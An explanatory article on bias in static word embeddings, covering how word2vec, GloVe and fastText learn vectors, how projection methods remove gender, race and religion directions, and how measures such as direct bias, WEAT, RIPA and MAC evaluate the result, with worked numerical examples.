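# Removing gender, age, race, religion and LGBTQ+ bias from word embeddings by projection

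## Static word embeddings and the social associations they carry

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector (a list of numbers), whatever sentence the word appears in. Programs learn the table from large bodies of text, giving similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Other software then uses the vectors in place of the words, for example to match a search query to documents or to sort customer messages by tone. The vectors also reflect the writers' assumptions about women and men, ethnic and religious groups, and old people. Since about 2016, researchers have published methods for removing these assumptions, first for gender and later for other protected categories, namely race, religion, age and sexual orientation. The methods find the direction in which the vectors of contrasting words such as "he" and "she" differ, and subtract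 that direction from the vectors of other words.

### From contexts to vectors

The learning relies on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is good sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

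The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. For each word, a program counts how often every other word appears within, say, four places of it, and the row of counts is the word's vector. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Comparing two rows takes a little geometry. The dot product of two vectors, written a·b, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The length |a| is the square root of a·a. Frequent words have long vectors and therefore large dot products with almost everything, so the usual measure of similarity divides the lengths out:

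cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (−4, 3) each have length 5, since √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of a and b is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The dot product of a and c is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are orthogonal and neither has any component along the other. Dividing a by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two unit vectors equals their cosine. Work on bias in embeddings usually scales every word vector to unit length at the start.

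Modern embeddings replace the long rows of counts with short vectors of about 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Google's word2vec was the first widely used program for learning them. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

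In the form of skip-gram now in common use, prediction comes down to a yes-or-no question. From the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam" the program takes "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair, then draws a few random words to make false ones, such as "apricot" and "aardvark". Each word has a vector w for its role as target and another, c, for its role as context. The estimated probability that a context word really occurs near the target is

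σ(c·w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w))

and training nudges the vectors, pair by pair, to raise this number for true pairs and lower it for false ones. Nobody tells the program that apricots resemble peaches. But both words occur near "jam" and "ripe", so training pulls both target vectors toward the same context vectors, and in doing so brings them close to each other.

GloVe, from Stanford, works from a table of counts for the whole corpus, and its derivation is the clearest account of why the difference between two vectors should mean anything. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the words "ice" and "steam". In their corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. So the ratios pick out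 whatever separates ice from steam, and cancel the rest. Pennington and colleagues looked for vectors whose differences reproduce the ratios, which leads to the condition that for any two words i and j and any context word k, approximately,

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·cₖ = log [ P(k near i) / P(k near j) ]

When the two words are "he" and "she" instead of "ice" and "steam", the difference between their vectors encodes how much more likely each context word is to appear near one pronoun than the other. This includes occupations like "engineer" as well as words like "beard" and "pregnant".

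The third common program, fastText, came from Facebook. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, kept the skip-gram training but built each word's vector as the sum of vectors for the word itself and for the strings of three to six characters inside it. Markers at the edges of words keep the pronoun "her" distinct from the "her" in "where". The program can therefore build a vector for a word that did not appear in its training text. This is of some practical use for the vocabulary of social identity, which changes quickly. When Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on recent text, the new vocabulary included "nonbinary", "lgbtqia" and "transwoman", all of which were missing from the comparable 2014 vectors.

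### Analogies, good and bad

If the difference between two word vectors carries meaning, it should transfer to other words. Mikolov and colleagues showed that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to "queen", so the difference between "king" and "man" is about the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman". To solve "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question.

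The search has to leave out the input words because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the nearest word is usually one of them or a variant. For "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the arithmetic gives "potato" or "potatoes" rather than "brown". The method works well for frequent words and for relations such as capital cities or verb endings, and less well elsewhere. On the standard Google test of nearly 20,000 analogies, the best of the new vectors that Carlson and colleagues trained scored about 72%, the same as the 2014 vectors.

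In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". The researchers also searched automatically for pairs of words whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to "she" minus "he", limiting the distance between the two words to keep them related in topic. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers rated 72 of the pairs appropriate to gender, including "queen" and "king" and "convent" and "monastery". At least half saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including "sewing" and "carpentry", "nurse" and "surgeon", and "softball" and "baseball".

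Analogies are vivid but not very strong evidence. Because the search excludes the input words, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot return "doctor", even when its vector is the closest match. The pair search has a similar limit because it only considers pairs of different words.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scaling the result to unit length gives a direction from "he" to "she". The dot product of any other word's vector with this direction gives the word's position along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose these two words because they are frequent and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also mean humankind or serve as a verb. Of the occupations they tested, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" lay furthest toward "he". The positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers'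 ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. They correlated at 0.81 with positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern is not limited to one program or to newspaper text.

Such associations also link words that don't refer to gender. On a line from "softball" to "football", "receptionist" falls well toward the softball end. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to their gender components. For "pitcher", which has a real connection with softball, the figure was about zero.

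Word embeddings carry associations with race and age as well as gender. On the line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations nearest "whites" included "parliamentarian", "legislator" and "lawyer", and those nearest "minorities" were "butler", "footballer", "socialite" and "crooner". This result depends on a single pair of words that are not clean opposites, so it is best read as an illustration. Caliskan and colleagues provided firmer evidence in 2017. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they found that African-American first names lay closer to unpleasant words in GloVe vectors than European-American first names did. They also found an association between old people's names and unpleasant words.

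### Meaning and stereotype

The vectors for "grandmother" and "nurse" both lie closer to "she" than to "he", but only "grandmother" is female by definition. Any method for removing gender bias needs a way to distinguish these two kinds of word. Removing the gender component from every word would erase part of the meaning of "grandmother", while sparing every word with a strong gender component would leave the bias in "nurse".

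A word's position between "he" and "she" in the vector space does not show whether its gender association comes from its definition or from a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They then labelled a word female if it was closer to "she" than to "he". These labels matched the crowd's for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Because the same direction captures both kinds of association about equally well, separating them requires other information.

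Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to start their list of gender-specific words. They found the words whose definitions mention terms such as "female" or "brother", picked by hand the 218 that seemed to them clearly gender-specific, and trained a classifier on the word vectors to extend the list to the full vocabulary of three million entries. The final list had 6,449 words, and they treated all the others as neutral. The classifier was about 95% accurate with the two classes weighted equally, but its F-score, which counts both misses and false alarms on the rare gendered words, was only 0.63.

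They acknowledged that choosing the words involved judgement. "Beard" is a male word unless one thinks of bearded women, "rabbi" is male in some congregations and not in others, and "nursing" can mean either a profession open to anyone or breastfeeding. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) also object that if the vectors are biased, a classifier trained on them is unreliable at identifying which words to correct. The objection seems right, though it applies to the extended list, not to the 218 words chosen by hand.

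Dwyer and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of association are mixed. A word's vector reflects how people used the word, which depends on its meaning but also on facts, attitudes and prejudices. The vector does not simply reflect how often words appear side by side. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to remark on the exception, so a count of neighbouring words would link "nurse" more strongly to "male". The trained vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female", because training draws on all the contexts in which the word appears.

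Some stereotyped associations roughly match real statistics, so one could argue that an embedding should keep them, or that society should be corrected instead of the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues answered with a hypothetical search engine that ranks two students' web pages, identical except that one says John and the other Mary. If the vectors put "computer programmer" nearer to male names, a search for computer science students ranks John's page higher, which makes the existing gender imbalance worse. They accepted that some applications might have good reason to keep the original vectors, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

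### Where static embeddings are still in use

The language models behind present-day chatbots compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example: a static embedding has a single vector for "bank", which blends the place that holds money with the side of a river, while a model such as BERT or GPT produces a different vector in each sentence. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports Ethayarajh's 2019 calculation that static vectors can account for less than 5% of the variance in BERT's vectors. The difference also affects debiasing, because correcting the entry for "nurse" in a static table corrects it for every program that uses the table, whereas context-dependent vectors offer no single entry to correct.

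Static embeddings are still used mainly because looking up a vector takes far less computing than running a neural network over a sentence. Dwyer and colleagues describe them as still widely used in industry for this reason, and found potential uses in financial firms, from customer chatbots to back-office document search. The savings matter for services that must answer within a few milliseconds, which *SwiftEmbed* (2025) addresses, and for machines without graphics processors, which *StaRSE* (2026) targets with its static encoder for Russian sentences. Some newer static embeddings are distilled from context-dependent models.

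Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that static vectors remain attractive to social scientists as measuring instruments, because a researcher can draw a direction through them, place words along it and check the result against the nearest neighbours. Removing a society's stereotypes from the vectors would destroy the data for researchers who want to measure those stereotypes. Research on debiasing static embeddings also continues. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested projection methods on word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch, which draws on a knowledge graph.

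### Finding a subspace and removing it

All the projection methods have two steps. In the first, someone chooses defining sets, which are groups of words meant to differ only in the social group they name, such as "he" and "she" or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". The differences within those sets give a unit vector g, the bias direction, or several directions that together span a bias subspace. One pair is seldom enough. For example, the difference between "grandfather" and "grandmother" reflects more than gender because "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which vectors vary most.

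The second step subtracts from a word vector w its component along g:

w′ = w − (w·g) g

Scaled to unit length, the three small vectors from earlier are (0.6, 0.8) for "nurse", (0.8, 0.6) for "she" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "he". "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". The two pronouns differ only in the first coordinate, so g is (1, 0), and the component of "nurse" along it is 0.6. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) at unit length, which has a cosine of 0.6 with each pronoun. In a real embedding, the two words of a pair also differ in ways that g does not capture, so the subtraction alone does not make a word's distances to them equal. Hard debiasing adds an adjustment that does.

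Early proposals differed on which words should go through the second step. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that Ben Schmidt, working independently, had proposed in 2015 to remove gender from an embedding entirely, with one direction for each pair of words. Their own method keeps the gender component of words that are gendered by definition. They also wrote their procedure for sets of any size, not just pairs, so that others could apply it to race or religion.

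## Measuring bias and retained meaning

To judge a projection, researchers measure how much bias remains in the vectors and how much of their meaning survives. They could instead test a finished application, but its training data may add bias of its own, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. In most papers on debiasing, researchers therefore measure the vectors themselves. The available measures often disagree, and Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) concede in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* that few if any of them are completely sound.

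### Direct bias

Direct bias is the average size of the words' components along the bias direction. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral and a unit direction g, Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

where |N| is the number of words and c sets the strictness. With c = 1 the result is the average absolute cosine. With c = 0 any overlap with g counts as 1, however small, which might suit an admissions system where even a slight preference is unacceptable.

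Direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. In 300 dimensions, however, a random unit vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations' average is less than twice what would be expected by chance.

As a test of debiasing, the measure has a more serious problem. Projection removes exactly the quantity that direct bias measures:

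(w − (w·g) g)·g = w·g − w·g = 0

After projection, every word scores zero on direct bias, even if its vector still contains other traces of the stereotype. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that removing the first principal component of the gender pairs reduced direct bias almost to zero in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, while removing any later component by itself hardly changed it. Both results are close to what the arithmetic guarantees, because principal components are at right angles to each other.

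Direct bias also depends on g being the right direction. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it isn't. One group's words have the vectors (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their counterparts in the other group have (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups differ consistently only horizontally, but the pairs vary more vertically, so principal component analysis picks the vertical direction. A word at (0, 1) is equally similar to both groups on average, yet its direct bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) has an average cosine of 0.45 with one group and −0.45 with the other, but its direct bias is 0. The example is artificial, but a milder version of this error could occur wherever the differences between paired words point in different directions.

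### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT does not need a bias direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasant words. WEAT uses cosines in place of reaction times. It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

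s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y:

S = Σ s(x) − Σ s(y)

The effect size compares the averages and divides by the spread:

d = [mean of s(x) − mean of s(y)] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Take "programmer" and "engineer" as X, "nurse" and "librarian" as Y, male words as A and female words as B, with these invented cosines:

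| Word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| engineer | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| nurse | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. The two averages, 0.15 and −0.15, differ by 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four associations, 0.158, gives an effect size of 1.90. The largest possible effect size is 2, a limit given in a footnote to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same work.

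The permutation test then pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculates the share of splits whose statistic exceeds the observed one. Four words allow six splits, and none has a statistic above the observed 0.60, so p = 0. This is weak evidence, because one of the six splits must have the largest statistic. With eight names in each set there are 12,870 splits, so a small p-value is informative.

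Caliskan and colleagues tested how GloVe vectors associate flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, and obtained an effect size of 1.50. With pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect size was also 1.41 for European-American and African-American names and 1.21 for young and old people's names. For male and female names with career and family words, it was 1.81. The researchers warn against comparing these values with results from people, because the "subjects" of the test are words.

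The effect size is a poor measure of how much bias a method has removed. If every association in the table shrank to a tenth of its value, the test statistic would fall to 0.06, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the effect size would still be 1.90. Adding 0.30 to all four associations, so that every occupation leaned male, would also leave the effect size at 1.90.

The effect size can even fall as bias increases. If the associations were 0.20, 0.60, −0.60 and −0.20, every word in the table would be more biased than before, but the effect size would drop to 1.79. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to the denominator, because the score is highest when the words within each set are most alike. *The SAME score* (2022) gives an example with real occupations, in which switching to more strongly stereotyped words makes the effect size misleading.

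A score of zero doesn't mean that the words are neutral either. If X and Y each contained one word at 0.20 and one at −0.20, their averages would be equal and the effect size would be 0. If all the associations were exactly equal, as in a perfectly debiased embedding, the effect size would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Papers also differ in what they call a WEAT score, so their numbers are not always comparable. The word association formula printed in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) has a maximum where the original has a mean. For a word with cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 to the words in A and 0.3 and 0.3 to those in B, the mean version gives 0 and the maximum version gives 0.2. The maximum may be a misprint, but anyone who followed the printed formula would get different scores. Kresin and colleagues describe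 their score as the difference between the two target sets' associations, without mentioning the standard deviation.

### Word frequency and RIPA

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT can find bias where the training text has none. They call a word w unbiased between x and y if the co-occurrence statistic behind the embedding is the same for w and x as for w and y. If the embedding reproduces these statistics exactly, and its word and context vectors differ only by a constant factor, this means w·x = w·y.

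WEAT uses cosines, which divide dot products by the lengths of the vectors. If w has equal dot products with x and y, its cosines with them can still differ when x and y have different lengths, and a word vector's length depends on the word's frequency. For example, if w has length 1, both dot products are 2, and x and y have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. WEAT then assigns w an association of 0.1, even though w is neutral under the dot-product definition.

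Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. This claim is too strong, because Schröder and colleagues identified conditions under which WEAT underestimates bias. The proof also assumes perfect reconstruction, which a real embedding only approximates. The problem may be small for gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally frequent in most text. Pleasant and unpleasant words, the attributes in the race and age tests, may not be equally frequent.

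Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed how easy it is to rig a small test. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. A test with one target word on each side has only two ways to split the targets, so the effect size must be 2 or −2 and the p-value 0 or 0.5. Tests this small are therefore useless. For larger tests, the reversal is the greater worry, because it came from replacing one reasonable pair of gender words with another.

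Their alternative is the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w·b

where b is the bias direction and w keeps its original length. For a single pair x and y in an ideal skip-gram embedding, RIPA is proportional to log [P(w near x) / P(w near y)], the same kind of ratio from which GloVe was derived. Researchers can therefore compare a word's association in the vectors with its association in the text.

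In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were no more gendered than in the text. Their average absolute RIPA was 0.119 in the vectors and 0.125 in the text. The average for the 68 words from stereotyped analogies was higher in the vectors, at 0.450 compared with 0.253 in the text. "Nurse" scored −1.047 in the vectors and −0.190 in the text, with negative values indicating a female association. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this amplification to the contexts that words share.

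RIPA has no significance test, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors do not store those counts. It also shares the main weakness of direct bias, which is that projecting out b sets it to zero. For unit vectors, RIPA's absolute value is the same as direct bias. Schröder and colleagues defend cosines because document clustering and similarity search use them directly, and because nobody has established what a vector's length means for fairness.

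### Mean average cosine distance

WEAT compares two groups, which is awkward for religion or race. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, proposed MAC for any number of groups. It takes a set T of group words, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and several sets of attribute words that should have no connection with them, such as "violent" and "liberal". For each group word t and each attribute set Aⱼ, it averages the cosine distance:

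D(t, Aⱼ) = mean of [1 − cos(t, a)] over the words a in Aⱼ

MAC is the mean of D over all combinations of group words and attribute sets. The paper calls it mean average cosine *similarity*, but the formula uses distances. A value of 1 means group words and attributes are at right angles on average, and Manzini and colleagues interpret movement toward 1 as a reduction in bias.

MAC never compares one group with another. Here are invented cosines with the single attribute "violent":

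| | church | mosque | Gap between groups | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| After debiasing | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The distances afterwards are 1.15 and 0.85, which average to a perfect 1.00 even though the gap between the two groups has widened. Cosines of 0.40 for both words would give a MAC of 0.60, which counts as biased even though the groups are treated alike. Manzini and colleagues also run a paired t-test on the distances before and after debiasing, which can show that the average distance changed but not that the groups ended up closer to equal.

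MAC is still somewhat useful, for example when the attributes are insults and one may want every group to be far from them, not just equally close. But a rise in MAC is weak evidence that differences between groups have shrunk.

### Rankings and analogies

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, wanted automatic tests that did not require crowd workers to judge analogies. Their Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) averages the male words into one vector and the female words into another, then ranks a list of professions by cosine similarity to each. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For n professions without ties,

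ECT = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (n(n² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a profession's two ranks. Suppose the male ranking is doctor, engineer, teacher, nurse and the female ranking is nurse, doctor, teacher, engineer. The differences are 1, 2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 14, and ECT is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Identical rankings give 1.

ECT compares only rankings, so it would be 1 even if every profession were closer to the male average by the same amount. The untreated GloVe vectors already scored 0.798, which leaves little room for improvement. The test is also somewhat circular when it uses the same word pairs that define the bias direction, because projection pulls the two averages together and makes their rankings similar almost automatically. Dev and Phillips partly dealt with this by adding a version of ECT based on first names. In their WEAT tests for race and age, they used half the names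 to find the direction and the other half to measure the result.

The Embedding Quality Test (EQT) completes analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" An answer counts as unbiased if it is a plural or synonym of the profession in the question, and EQT is the share of unbiased answers over all gender pairs and professions:

EQT = unbiased answers / all analogies tested

EQT scores are low even for good embeddings. Untreated vectors scored 0.128 in Dev and Phillips's experiments and 0.075 for gender in those of Omrani and colleagues. The synonyms come from WordNet, a lexical database that does not list "psychologist" under "psychiatrist", so that answer counts as a failure, as does "archeologist" for "archaeologist". Dev and Phillips also note that "nurse" and "chair" count as equally wrong answers for "doctor", so a low score can mean either stereotyped analogies or nonsensical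 ones. Omrani and colleagues caution against interpreting small differences in EQT, which is sensible because the score depends so much on the synonym list.

### Recovering the former groups

All these measures compare neutral words with words or directions that represent a group. A stereotype can also show up in the distances among neutral words themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a measure for this, which they applied to "receptionist" and "softball". Write w⊥ for the vector w without its component along g. For unit vectors w and v, the gender share of their similarity is

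β(w, v) = [w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w·v)

It is the fraction by which the similarity falls when the gender component is removed. The remaining similarity counts as unrelated to gender, so projected vectors score zero on this measure too.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) challenged that assumption by testing for residual bias. They excluded words gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their positions on the gender direction in the original embedding. They then tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors in three ways.

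- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and let k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, divide them into two clusters without seeing the labels. The score is the share of words whose cluster matches their label. Chance would give about 50%.
- **Neighbours.** For each word they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had been male-biased or female-biased, then correlated this share with the word's original bias.
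- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Their version of this classifier can draw curved boundaries, so it can use patterns that no single direction captures.

On hard-debiased vectors, all three recovered much of the original grouping. Researchers disagree about what this proves. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the groups may reflect other differences that coincide with gender stereotypes, such as types of occupation. The word lists make this plausible, because the words labelled male include "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery", while those labelled female include "watercolors", "sew" and "diets". A classifier could do well by separating sport from crafts. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that projection removes bias only relative to the chosen word pairs, so some traces of gender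 should be expected.

Gonen and Goldberg are concerned more with what a program could do with the groups than with why they persist. A résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to score typically male vocabulary higher without using any gendered words. This could happen whether the classifier picks up gender itself or a correlated topic such as sport. The recovery tests are therefore good evidence that a proxy for the group is still available, but weaker evidence that the projection missed part of gender itself.

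### Retained meaning

The usual check on retained meaning is a word-similarity benchmark, scored as the Spearman correlation between people's similarity ratings for pairs of words and the cosines of the same pairs' vectors. WordSim-353 has 353 pairs and SimLex-999 has 999. SimLex is stricter because its raters judged only similarity, not relatedness such as that between "coffee" and "cup". The untreated vectors of Dev and Phillips scored 0.637 on WordSim and 0.324 on SimLex. The relevant measure is how much the score on the same benchmark changes after debiasing.

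Another check is accuracy on the Google analogy test, where Dev and Phillips's vectors scored 0.623 before debiasing. Analogies depend on differences between vectors, so they can reveal damage that similarity ratings miss. But some of the questions concern family pairs such as "king" and "queen", and a method that removes gender from every word will score lower on them.

These benchmarks cover few words. The 353 pairs in WordSim contain at most 706 different words, while Dev and Phillips's vocabulary had 100,000. A score can therefore stay the same even if projection seriously damages the vectors of rarer words, including many names for social groups.

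Geometric measures can cover the whole vocabulary and need no human ratings. Kresin and colleagues used two. Mean vector displacement is the average distance that the N word vectors move, from v to v′:

MVD = (1/N) Σ |v − v′|

Neighbour stability is the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that stay the same:

NS(w) = (number of neighbours in both the old and the new list) / k

If eight of a word's ten nearest neighbours remain after debiasing, its stability is 0.8.

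Kresin and colleagues treat displacement as a sign of geometric damage, and found that it grew steadily as they removed more components. This growth is inevitable because removing one direction g moves each word vector v by exactly |v·g|, the size of the component removed, and removing further directions can only add to the distance. Displacement therefore measures how much a method removed from the vectors, but not whether it removed stereotype or meaning. Neighbour stability is more informative, because it shows whether a word keeps the same neighbours. But debiasing is meant to change some neighbours. If "nurse" loses "receptionist" and gains "surgeon", its stability falls, although many people would call the new list an improvement.

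## Computing a bias subspace for two groups and for more than two

The differences between paired words are not parallel, partly because some words, such as "grandfather", have second meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute this to the different stereotypes that different pairs carry and to random noise in word counts from any finite text. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the one or few directions that best fit a whole list of pairs.

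### Two groups

For a list of pairs, the calculation has four steps.

1. Average the two vectors of each pair, x and y, to get the pair's mean, μ = (x + y)/2.
2. Subtract the mean from both vectors. This leaves two half-vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions, (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2.
3. Stack the half-vectors from all the pairs as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the unit vector g for which the sum of squared dot products with the rows, Σ (r·g)², is largest.

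This g is the leading principal component and serves as the bias direction. Its explained variance is

Σ (r·g)² / Σ |r|², summed over the rows r

which equals 1 if all the differences are parallel. The next component is the best-fitting direction at right angles to g, and so on. Because g and −g fit equally well, a researcher has to check where a word such as "she" falls to know which end is female.

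Here are three pairs with invented two-dimensional vectors:

| Pair | Female word | Male word | Difference | Half-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | ±(1, 0) |
| mother, father | (4, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) | ±(1, 0.5) |
| gal, guy | (1, 3) | (−1, 4) | (2, −1) | ±(1, −0.5) |

Across the six half-vectors, the squared horizontal entries sum to 6, the squared vertical entries sum to 1, and the products of each vector's two entries sum to 0. The leading component is therefore (1, 0), which explains 6/7, or about 86%, of the variance.

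Squaring gives extra weight to pairs whose words lie far apart, since doubling a pair's difference quadruples its contribution. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every difference to unit length when they plotted explained variance, although their formal algorithm does not. The method has changed little since 2016. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) still subtracts each pair's midpoint, stacks the results and takes the leading component.

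### Why each pair needs its own mean

Textbook PCA starts by subtracting the average row from every row, and many standard programs do this automatically. If such a program receives the three differences from the table instead of the half-vectors, it subtracts their average, (2, 0), and leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the horizontal part, which all three pairs had in common. PCA then picks the vertical direction and reports an explained variance of 100%. Removing that direction from an embedding would not remove the gender component.

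Half-vectors avoid the problem because each has an exact opposite in the matrix, so their average is already zero. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove this for any list of pairs, which makes the procedure PCA in the strict sense. Kresin and colleagues write that they assume the differences are centred across pairs, which, taken literally, would mean that the pairs have no average gender difference. But their formula uses the raw differences without centring them, so the mistake seems to be in the wording rather than the calculation.

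Subtracting each pair's own mean removes what the two words share and keeps only their difference. If we instead subtract the average of all six words, the leading component also reflects whatever separates "mother" and "father" from "she" and "he", which turns it 41 degrees away from the horizontal in the example.

The result also depends on how the words are paired. Pairing "she" with "father", "mother" with "guy" and "gal" with "he" leaves the average difference at (2, 0), but the leading component tilts by 25 degrees and its explained variance drops to 73%. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) looked for this effect in real embeddings by shuffling the pairs, and *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with new code. In vectors trained on New York Times articles, explained variance usually fell steeply after the first component for correct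 pairs and more gradually for shuffled ones. The first component separated male words from female words when the gender pairs were correct, but placed "she" and "his" at the same end when they were shuffled.

PCA finds flat subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), but gender may not be arranged so simply. Vargas and Cotterell tested this with kernel PCA, a version that can find curved structures. They tried five kinds of curve and several combinations, and found no significant improvement over the flat version on WEAT, on a test of professions or on the recovery of former groups. Scores on the SimLex similarity benchmark were also about the same. These results are reasonable support for using a flat subspace for gender, but they do not show that it removes all the bias. Vargas and Cotterell did not test race or religion.

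### Three or more groups

With three religions there is no single difference to take, but every word still has a difference from the mean of its defining set. Manzini and colleagues therefore define the bias subspace for any number of groups as the first k components of

PCA { w − μᵢ : w in Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n }

where D₁ to Dₙ are the defining sets and μᵢ is the mean of set i. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, spell out that this means stacking the differences as rows, exactly as for pairs.

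Manzini and colleagues call finding this subspace their core contribution, but their formula is nearly the same as the one Bolukbasi and colleagues had already written for sets of any size. The earlier formula divides each set's contribution by the number of words in the set. The later one omits this division, which gives larger sets more weight when set sizes vary. The 2019 paper was new in applying the method to race and religion, with word lists and a measure to go with it.

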